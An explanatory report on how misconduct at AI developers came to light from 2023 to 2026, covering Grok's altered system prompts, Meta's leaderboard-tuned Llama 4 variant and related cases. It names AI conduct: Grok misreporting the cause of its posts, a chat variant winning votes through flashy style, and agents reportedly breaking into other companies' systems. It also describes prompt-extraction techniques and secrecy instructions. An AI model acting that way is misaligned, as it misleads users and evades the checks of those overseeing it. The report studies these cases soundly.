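# How misconduct at AI companies became public, 2023 to 2026

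## What counts as misconduct, as exposure, and as speed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the most capable general-purpose AI models and are called frontier AI developers. Much of their work, including model training, pre-release testing and staff contracts, happens out of public view. Since 2023 the public has nonetheless learned of much questionable conduct at these companies, often from someone other than the company. The cases range from altered instructions inside a chatbot to the terms on which employees left their jobs. In the summer of 2026 they came to include break-ins at other companies by OpenAI's AI agents, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

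Most of the safety commitments these companies made were voluntary, and in most places no regulator had the job of checking them. Users and outside researchers have caught some lapses from public material alone, so Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* somewhat overstates its case when it argues that disclosures by staff are probably the only way for the public, regulators and even AI workers to find out whether a company applies its own standards. Still, the reliance on staff disclosures is why so much depends on who happened to notice a lapse and whether they felt free to speak.

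### Misconduct

Misconduct here means breaking a rule or promise, making a misleading public claim, or concealing a harm. The rule can be a law, a contract or the company's own published policy. A claim can mislead even if each sentence in it is true, for example when a company advertises one model's test score but sells a different model. Concealment requires that someone at the company knew of the harm and hid it from the people it affected.

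A few terms recur in these cases. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before it reads the user's message. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. The Arena leaderboard (Chatbot Arena, later LMArena) ranks chatbots by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Vested equity is company shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a person from criticising the company, and it puts more pressure on them if they could lose money, such as vested equity, by breaking it.

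Part of this definition is now law in California, which enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing that risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they depart from it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* compares the reports that the act requires before a release to system cards. Skipping one, which was previously at most a broken promise, is now illegal. But the act is narrow. It defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so it doesn't cover an inflated score on a chatbot ranking.

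The act also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. The working definition has no such exemption. It covers claims that misled people, whether or not anyone meant them to, because outsiders can rarely establish intent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) set a precedent for this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. They found it impossible to tell deliberate fraud from gross negligence or plain mistakes, but the difference did not matter much for studying how bad conduct comes to light.

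### Why the label is contested

Sociologists disagree about whether wrongdoing exists before anyone names it. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the "Foundational" Grand Challenge* reports that their most cited definition comes from Greve and colleagues (2010), who define wrongdoing as behaviour that a "social-control agent" judges to have crossed a line between right and wrong. Such agents include regulators, professional associations and the media. On this view, a newspaper that presents a company's conduct as wrong helps to make it wrongful. The opposing, objectivist view holds that the conduct was already wrong before the newspaper reported it. The difference matters when reported cases increase, because the rise could reflect more wrongdoing or only more attention. Any count of AI scandals from 2023 to 2026 has this problem, because the companies were drawing much more attention by the end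 of the period.

The working definition leans towards the objectivist side because it ties the label to a rule, promise or claim that outsiders can usually read. It is therefore harder on developers that publish detailed commitments than on developers that publish none, since they have more promises to break. It also leaves out conduct that many people would consider reckless but that contradicts no rule. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) reported that in June 2024 a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of racing recklessly towards human-level AI and of asking leavers to sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Outsiders can check a contract term by reading it, but informed people could disagree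 indefinitely about whether the company was reckless.

Conduct that fits the definition varies widely in how certain it is. It is proven if a court or regulator has established it, or if anyone can verify it from public evidence. It is admitted if the company has confirmed the main facts, even if it rejects the critics' description of them. Everything else is alleged. A settlement alone does not make alleged conduct proven or admitted. In the sample that Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected, companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so legally the frauds remained allegations.

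A single case usually mixes admitted facts with allegations. In October 2026 three dismissed OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said that the company had fired them on pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI answered that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In KJZZ's account, both sides agree that OpenAI fired them, so the dismissals are admitted, but the motive and the breach of policy are alleged. Companies also sometimes describe someone as a disgruntled employee when a newspaper calls the same person a whistleblower.

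### Who noticed and who published

An exposure is the first public account of conduct that a company had not disclosed or had described misleadingly. The channel is the route by which the account reached the public, and there are seven:

- users, who see a product behave oddly;
- outside researchers, who test models or compare published documents;
- reporters;
- current or former staff;
- court filings, which can bring internal documents into the open;
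- affected organisations, such as a company whose systems an AI agent has entered;
- the developer itself.

Most exposures involve more than one of these routes. A former employee who knows about a contract term may need a reporter to reach an audience, and the reporter may have no other way to see the contract. The OpenAI group of June 2024 both published an open letter and spoke to the press. Several current employees endorsed the letter anonymously because they feared retaliation.

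Whistleblowing differs from exposure, which requires misconduct to become public. The standard definition of whistleblowing, by Near and Miceli (1985), covers any disclosure by present or former members of an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. An engineer who writes to a regulator has blown the whistle, but if the regulator keeps the letter private, exposure has yet to happen.

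It therefore makes sense to record who first noticed the conduct separately from who first published it. Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case to find who set the revelation in motion, and they credited the media only when a story cited no other source, named or unnamed. The media were first to report the vast majority of the frauds but had uncovered only 13 percent of them. But for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the economists credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* instead of Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press had labelled the whistleblower, because the story was already coming out when she contributed.

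Listing only who published each story would make journalism look like nearly the whole system, while listing only who noticed the misconduct would leave out the work of checking and publishing tips, without which many would go nowhere. It is also harder to identify who noticed than who published. As Dyck and colleagues concede, an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or analyst, so any count of who noticed probably gives employees too little credit. The same must be true of AI companies, where staff have had reasons to stay anonymous.

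### The clock

Timing a case takes five dates.

1. The start of the conduct: the day on which the company first broke the rule, made the claim or hid the harm.
2. First knowledge inside the company: the day on which someone there first recognised the problem.
3. Exposure: the day of the first public account.
4. Admission: the day on which the company confirmed the main facts.
5. Correction: the day on which the conduct itself changed.

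Three lags follow by subtraction:

- detection lag = date of exposure − date of start
- admission lag = date of admission − date of exposure
- correction lag = date of correction − date of exposure

The admission lag and the correction lag are both measured from exposure, so neither depends on the other. A company can change its conduct without admitting anything, or the reverse.

In this invented example, a chatbot company promises to delete users' conversations after 30 days. On 1 March 2024 it quietly stops. An engineer notices and tells her manager. She leaves the company that summer and tells a reporter.

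| Event (all invented) | Date | Days since start |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops deleting conversations | 1 March 2024 | 0 |
| The engineer tells her manager | 10 April 2024 | 40 |
| The newspaper publishes | 27 September 2024 | 210 |
| The company confirms the story | 4 October 2024 | 217 |
| Deletion resumes | 26 November 2024 | 270 |

The detection lag is 210 days, the admission lag 7 and the correction lag 60. Staff noticed the misconduct and a newspaper published it. The company knew for 170 of the 210 days before exposure. None of the three lags uses the date the company first knew, but that date helps show whether the company kept quiet or was unaware. It can also matter in law. Senate Bill 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, regardless of when the incident began. The date of first knowledge is also the hardest for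 outsiders to establish, since the evidence is usually in internal messages.

If the company makes the first disclosure and states the main facts, exposure and admission fall on the same day and the admission lag is zero. If it fixed the problem before anyone outside heard of it, the correction lag is negative. Start dates are often uncertain and tend to be set too late. Harrington and Wei (2017) point out in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* that the official start of a price-fixing cartel is often just the earliest date for which evidence exists. The true start may be earlier but is unlikely to be later, so measured durations tend to be too short. When the evidence only narrows a date to a period, giving the full range is more honest than giving the midpoint.

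### The cases nobody has found

Only exposed cases have a measurable detection lag. If two acts of misconduct began on the same day and only one has come to light, the hidden one will have the longer lag. An average over exposed cases leaves out the hidden ones, so it understates how long misconduct stays hidden.

Suppose that four fictional companies stopped deleting conversations on 1 March 2024, and that the public learns of each case after 90, 210, 600 and 1,500 days, respectively. Someone who calculates the average delay on 1 March 2026, 730 days after the start, knows of only three cases and gets 300 days, while the true average is 600.

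Epidemiologists call this right truncation, and it arises whenever they estimate a delay during an outbreak. The incubation period of a disease is the time from infection to first symptoms. Early in an outbreak, people with long incubation periods have not yet fallen ill, so they are missing from the data. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of COVID-19 in early 2020 in which the average incubation period was 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The difference was enough to raise the recommended quarantine from 10 days to 14.

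The correction is much harder for corporate misconduct. Symptoms generally appear within weeks, but a broken promise may never come to light, and nobody knows how many never do. Harrington and Wei show that the durations of discovered cartels, on their own, are compatible with almost all cartels being discovered or almost none. A small number of known cases is also weak evidence of good behaviour. *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) makes this point about the US securities regulator, whose accounting actions involve very few firms, more likely because its resources are limited than because misconduct is rare.

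How long the conduct lasts is a different question from how long it stays secret, and here the bias can go either way. Harrington and Wei model a cartel that in each period collapses by itself with probability $\lambda$ and, if it survives, meets discovery with probability $\rho$. It lasts on average

$$\frac{1}{\lambda + \rho - \lambda\rho}$$

periods, or about 5.3 if both probabilities are 10 percent. If all cartels share the same probabilities, the discovered ones are a fair sample and their average duration is right. If some cartels are easier to discover than others, the easy ones crowd the sample, and since discovery cuts them short, the average comes out too low. If some are more prone to collapse, they tend to vanish before anyone finds them, and the average comes out too high. In most of their simulations the error stayed under 20 percent. An instruction that a developer slips into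 a chatbot and removes an hour later resembles the cartel that collapses early: it may well leave no trace. So the known cases could overstate how long misconduct at AI companies typically lasts even though they understate how long it stays secret.

The admission and correction lags are less affected by this problem, because the case is already known by then. If a company has confirmed nothing by October 2026, one can keep the case in the count and record the days elapsed so far as a minimum.

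## How did users discover the changes to Grok's instructions?

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It answers questions in its own app and publicly on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a post. In February, May and July 2025, users noticed strange or slanted answers from Grok, and each time xAI confirmed that the chatbot's instructions had changed. Also in July, users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering, although its system prompt didn't mention him.

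### How users read a system prompt

Editing a system prompt is a quick and cheap way to change a chatbot because it requires no retraining. The prompt is ordinary text, and users can often get it by asking the chatbot. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland, persuaded the most popular chatbots to print theirs. The prompts ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the *Washington Post*. Odd behaviour can also reveal an instruction, such as when a chatbot keeps returning to a subject nobody raised.

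A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence until something else confirms it, because a language model generates likely text and a made-up prompt can look as likely as the real one. In July 2025 a subscriber asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, for its prompt, and got a message that it was unable to show it. Asked whether the prompt contained an order to keep it secret, the model answered "Yes". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first took this as a sign that xAI had begun to hide its instructions. A later screenshot showed Grok 4 Heavy printing a prompt, which suggested that the earlier failure was a display fault. But the printed text could also have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model might have found through a search. Willison concluded that he couldn't tell whether xAI was hiding the prompt, even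 with the model's "Yes".

Users can partly check whether a chatbot has revealed its real instructions by asking for them repeatedly, since an invented prompt would tend to vary between attempts. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that same month, Willison described in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* how he asked for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, which persuaded him that it was probably genuine. Users can also test whether the chatbot behaves as the text implies. Confirmation from the company is better evidence than either check, and xAI provided it within a day in February 2025.

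### February: the sources on Musk and Trump

Days after Grok 3's release, users got it to name Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. On 23 February 2025, a user known as Wyatt Walls, who posts about AI and law, shared screenshots of part of its prompt, VentureBeat reported. One line read: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Other users found the same rule when they asked Grok to share its thought process, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

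Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the instruction on X the same day. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that he said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. The account of who added the instruction and why relies on Babuschkin's word.

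Musk had been promoting Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and the hidden instruction made that claim misleading no matter who wrote it. Babuschkin argued that the episode showed that the system worked, because xAI let users read its prompts. He had a point, since a user caught an edit that the company's own checks had let through. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this line only kept Grok from pasting the prompt into its answers by accident.

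### May: "white genocide"

By xAI's account, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025. That day the bot answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. A user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay got a reply about farm attacks and an anti-apartheid song. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and two news outlets confirmed it independently. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

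This time, users noticed the change in Grok's behaviour before they saw any text of its instructions. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci then got Grok to print what looked like the new instruction. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against trusting this output, since all chatbots make things up. The abruptness of the change in Grok's replies was a better clue. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very fast, with no regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt.

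xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday 15 May it confirmed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It did not say who was responsible. Its statement was also short on detail, so Tufekci's text was right in outline but its wording remains unconfirmed. Also on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested a side effect of the same edit, because the text that Tufekci obtained reportedly called for scepticism towards mainstream narratives. The timing is awkward for that explanation, since the South Africa replies had stopped the day before.

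xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, because someone had got around the existing review. And it would set up a monitoring team, on duty around the clock, to respond to bad answers. When heise, in *Manipulation of the system prompt*, looked at the first published prompts, it found mainly technical instructions and no evidence of an attempt to influence content.

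### July: the antisemitic posts

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler. The times below come mostly from xAI's own statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, and from Czopek's record of the posts. Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025) dates the edit to the published prompt to the Sunday, but Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) for *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that it happened on the Monday.

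| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| Sunday 6 July | xAI edits the published prompt: Grok should assume that media viewpoints are biased and not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update brings old instructions back into use, by xAI's account |
| Tuesday 8 July, 7:53 AM | Quiroz-Gutierrez reports users' complaints of a rightward tilt |
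| Tuesday morning | xAI notices bad replies, by its own account |
| Tuesday, about 3 PM | xAI disables the bot, 16 hours after the update |
| Tuesday, about 4 PM | Grok's account on X announces the removal of "inappropriate posts" |
| Friday 11 July, late | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

On the Tuesday, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", tied Jewish surnames to anti-white activism and named Hitler as the man to deal with this supposed problem. Neo-Nazi accounts were encouraging it by then, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which carried a report by the broadcaster NPR. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

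xAI's full account was more specific. Its engineers ran experiments on the instructions to find the lines at fault, and they blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these lines led Grok to echo whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. Grok's own account had been different. At about 3 PM on the Tuesday it attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", and no earlier model appears in xAI's explanation.

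Willison relayed a comment from Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain Grok's behaviour. Bicking argued that other companies' models don't turn to Nazism after a small change to their instructions, so xAI's training and safeguards must have been looser to begin with. His objection is compatible with xAI's account, because the old lines in the prompt could have set off the behaviour in a model that was already unusually easy to influence.

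### Did the remedies work?

The July posts happened despite all three remedies. The review rule was aimed at employees who edit the prompt on their own, but xAI attributed the July change to a routine code update that pulled in old text by mistake. A check on prompt edits can easily miss text added in other ways. xAI made the 6 July edit openly, however, and if a review took place, the "politically incorrect" line passed it.

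If xAI had set up the monitoring team by then, the team was slow. Even if staff noticed the bad replies only at the very end of the morning, the bot kept running for another three hours. It's unclear who noticed first. The 11 July statement says xAI noticed the problem itself, but the 8 July post, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), refers to xAI "being made aware of the content" and thanks X's users for helping it identify the problem quickly.

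Publishing Grok's instructions exposed only some of the changes. Because the 6 July edit was public, reporters and Hansen could quote the new lines before xAI had explained anything. But Willison searched the published history for the line about offending people and found that it had never been there. For 16 hours, Grok had been running on instructions that xAI had not published. That broke the promise xAI made in May, and it is a clearer case of misconduct than the posts, which xAI presents as an accident. The mismatch may also have been an accident. According to Willison, xAI updated the repository by hand, so text accidentally added through the code would not appear there. He recommended automatic updates.

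Publishing instructions incompletely can also mislead the people who rely on them. Before xAI explained the outburst, Willison's best guess was that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims had caused it. xAI seems to have suspected them too, since it removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday. On 15 July it restored the permission to make such claims, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Restoring it makes sense if xAI trusted its diagnosis, but that diagnosis rests on its own internal tests.

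### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, a day after the antisemitic posts. Within two days users on X had noticed searches for Musk's opinions in the reasoning that Grok 4 displays before an answer. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, bought a subscription and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed steps included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel". The result wasn't stable, however. In another user's test Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Testers saw searches for Musk's views on abortion and immigration too, but not on the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

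To check whether another hidden instruction was the cause, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support" in his question, Grok ran broader searches and set out the arguments on both sides in a table. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it often searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

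xAI later gave much the same explanation. On 13 July a note in the published prompt described the behaviour as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. On 15 July xAI acknowledged the problem in a public statement and added an instruction that answers must not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A similar ban was still in the Grok prompt that in.gr described in May 2026. Perhaps retraining had not removed the tendency, or perhaps xAI kept the line as a precaution.

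Whether this was misconduct is debatable. There is no evidence that xAI planned it, but the working definition of misconduct does not require intent, and Musk was promoting Grok 4 as truth-seeking while it consulted his own opinions. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, which might have disclosed the behaviour.

### How fast the discoveries were

| Episode | Detection lag | Admission lag | Correction lag |
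|---|---|---|---|
| February: sources on Musk and Trump | Unknown, probably a week at most | Same day | Same day |
| May: "white genocide" | Less than a day | 1 day | Same day |
| July: antisemitic posts | Under 16 hours from the code update, up to 2 days from the published edit | Same day for the posts, 3 days for the cause | Same day |
| July: searches for Musk's views | Up to 2 days | 2 days (note in the prompt) to 4 days (statement) | 4 days |

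The February start date is the least certain because xAI never gave one, and the estimate assumes that the instruction was no older than Grok 3, released that week. The claim of a same-day correction comes from Babuschkin, though MacRumors (2025) found two days later that Grok appeared to be mentioning Musk and Trump again.

All these lags are short, largely because millions of people were using Grok and, in May and July, its worst replies appeared in public on X. The replies were also absurd enough for anyone to notice. An edit that made Grok slightly more evasive about a question few people ask could have lasted far longer.

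### Discoveries in 2026

Users kept finding instructions in 2026, including at other companies. In April Willison quoted a line from the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that barred it from mentioning goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were relevant. Users had noticed that ChatGPT mentioned goblins oddly often, and OpenAI apparently added the line in response. The instruction broke no rule and harmed nobody, but as at xAI, people noticed odd behaviour first and then found the text of an instruction.

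The case closest to Grok's involved Meta's WhatsApp. In October 2026 Dan Zaltman, an analyst at Redact, examined 545 pages of WhatsApp's help centre. According to *Скандальный слив кода*, the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина's summary of a *Wired* report, he found 102 hidden blocks of instructions for a support chatbot in the code of about 80 pages. One instructed the bot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. Another instructed it not to cite privacy laws, even when the user raised them. *Wired* found the same text in archived copies of the pages. A spokesman said that Meta had meant the blocks only for its internal chatbot, that a technical error had exposed them, and that support bots should explain WhatsApp's features and not give legal advice. Meta removed the text after *Wired* asked about it. Zaltman could read the instructions in the pages' code, so he did not have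 to rely on a chatbot's description of them.

Publishing prompts has not become the norm. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. xAI has a public GitHub repository for the prompts of its chat assistant and its bot on X, so his statement is too strong unless he excluded xAI because of gaps like the one he found in July 2025.

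### Changes that leave no text

Even a complete archive of instructions would cover only part of what shapes a chatbot. A developer can also change a model through training, which alters the numbers inside it. Users may then notice that the answers are different, but they will find no written instruction that explains the change.

By 13 April 2025, seven weeks after xAI reverted the February instruction, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. They gave a vague answer instead, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on xAI's servers, but could not check. When someone called for openness about such methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

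The *New York Times* later used the published prompts to measure how much instructions alone could change Grok's answers. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. So the prompt had a large effect, but it did not override everything the model had learned in training. The method requires the text of the instructions, so it can't test any that xAI never published.

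*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok on abortion. In conversations from February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first question. When the same conversations were repeated with Grok 4.3 in July, it took a position on the first question for 34 percent of strongly liberal users. The study concludes that outsiders cannot tell whether the change was deliberate or a side effect of other training decisions. They also can't repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

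## How did researchers find that the Llama 4 on the leaderboard was a different model?

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released two models in its Llama 4 series and advertised the larger one, Maverick, with a rating that put it second on the Arena leaderboard. By Sunday, outsiders had worked out that the Maverick on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released. They could compare the two because Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Meta's announcement also mentioned the difference, in a phrase that was easy to miss.

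### How votes become a rating

Visitors to Arena ask their own questions and can declare a tie between the two anonymous answers. Arena calls each such contest a battle. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports and online games, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain. It gives every model one number for its strength and chooses the numbers that best fit all the votes together. If one model leads another by $d$ points, its expected share of wins, leaving ties aside, is

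$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64 battles in 100. With a lead of 17 points, it should win only about 52. Many models have similar ratings, so a model can climb several places by winning only slightly more often.

Visitors vote for the answer they prefer and may not check whether it is correct. A long, friendly answer with headings and bold type can look more thorough than a short, correct one. If two models were equally accurate but one won 64 percent of the votes on style alone, Arena would rate it 100 points higher. In an article on factual accuracy, Arena defended rewarding style on the grounds that communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, but worried that a stylish answer could hide obvious errors. The leaderboard therefore has an option called style control,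 which estimates how much features such as length and formatting help an answer win and removes that advantage from the ratings.

### From the release to the confirmation

Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the rating system that Arena used before Bradley-Terry, and people still use the name.) The score put Maverick above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), fine print in Meta's materials described the tested version as "optimized for conversationality".

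Before the launch, Reddit users had been listing models on Arena that they suspected were Llama 4 prototypes. Developers often test unreleased models there under invented names. Someone commenting in the newsletter thezvi guessed that Meta had tried seven or more.

After the launch, people who ran the downloadable Maverick found that it behaved very differently from the one on Arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), by the researcher Nathan Lambert, described the Arena version's character as "juvenile" and the public version as smart and reasonable in tone. The wording of Meta's announcement confirmed that there were two models, which this contrast alone did not prove because an outside service can run a model badly.

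TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported the mismatch on Sunday 6 April, and The Verge credits it as the first outlet to do so. On Monday a Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and confirmed that the Arena entry was a chat-optimised version. Late on Monday or early on Tuesday, depending on the time zone, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

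LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the questions, both answers and the votes. In them, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A reporter who read the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters kept choosing answers that were wordy and often wrong. Surge AI gave the example of a user who asked Maverick for the time and got bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge AI also disagreed with 52 percent of the 500 votes it checked from across the leaderboard. However, it sells human evaluations of AI models, so it gains if customers distrust free public votes.

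Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. If length and formatting had been the experimental version's only advantages, the adjustment should have moved it much closer to the public version. Meta's tuning had probably changed something else that voters liked, such as tone, although the two ranks may not come from the same kind of list. The Decoder also warned against reading much into ranks, since the score gaps were often marginal and some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used ones.

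### Was the fine print enough?

In Meta's defence, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. But nothing on the leaderboard showed that the freely available Maverick was a different model, so developers choosing a model could easily assume that the rating applied to the one they could download. Willison told The Verge that the second place had really impressed him and that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print. He called the score "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

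The announcement was therefore misleading, even though each statement in it was accurate. The mismatch is proven, because anyone could read the wording and compare the models. The fine print doesn't settle whether Meta meant to mislead. Meta disclosed the difference there, so it wasn't trying to hide it completely, but it didn't put the disclosure next to the model's name, where more readers would have seen it.

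The detection lag and the admission lag, counted to Gabriel's statement, were each about one day. LMArena made the correction, and had the public version on its leaderboard within six days of TechCrunch's report. In the statement, Gabriel did not offer to withdraw the rating or release the experimental model. The speed was due in large part to Meta's own openness. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own app, outsiders would have had a harder time showing that a different model had earned the rating.

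### The claim that Meta trained on test sets

A more serious anonymous accusation spread at the same time, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions and answers of the benchmarks on which it then reported scores. A model trained this way can memorise the answers, which makes its score a poor measure of how it handles new questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied on X, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to outside services that had not yet set the models up properly.

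One result fits his explanation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, first gave the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, 36 points on its index. Scout's score rose to 43 after the company began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", The Decoder reported. The original grading had therefore caused part of Scout's low score. Maverick gained only one point, from 49 to 50. None of this rules out training on test sets, since a model that had memorised a public benchmark would do well on it whoever ran the test.

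Unfamiliar tests are more informative than familiar benchmarks. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests how well models follow long narratives. With texts of 120,000 tokens (word fragments), Maverick scored 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent, compared with 90.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens. If a model does well on familiar benchmarks but badly on a new one, its training data may have included the familiar ones. But Maverick and Scout may also just be bad at long texts.

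Any contamination could also have been accidental. Developers train on huge amounts of internet text, and heise online points out that this text often includes common benchmarks, so a model can learn test answers from it. Proving the anonymous claim of deliberate conduct would take training records or testimony from someone who had seen them.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been really upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved. His remarks go further than what outsiders had shown in April 2025, because he spoke of more than one benchmark. His published remarks don't mention training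 on a test's answers, which is different from choosing the best model for each test.

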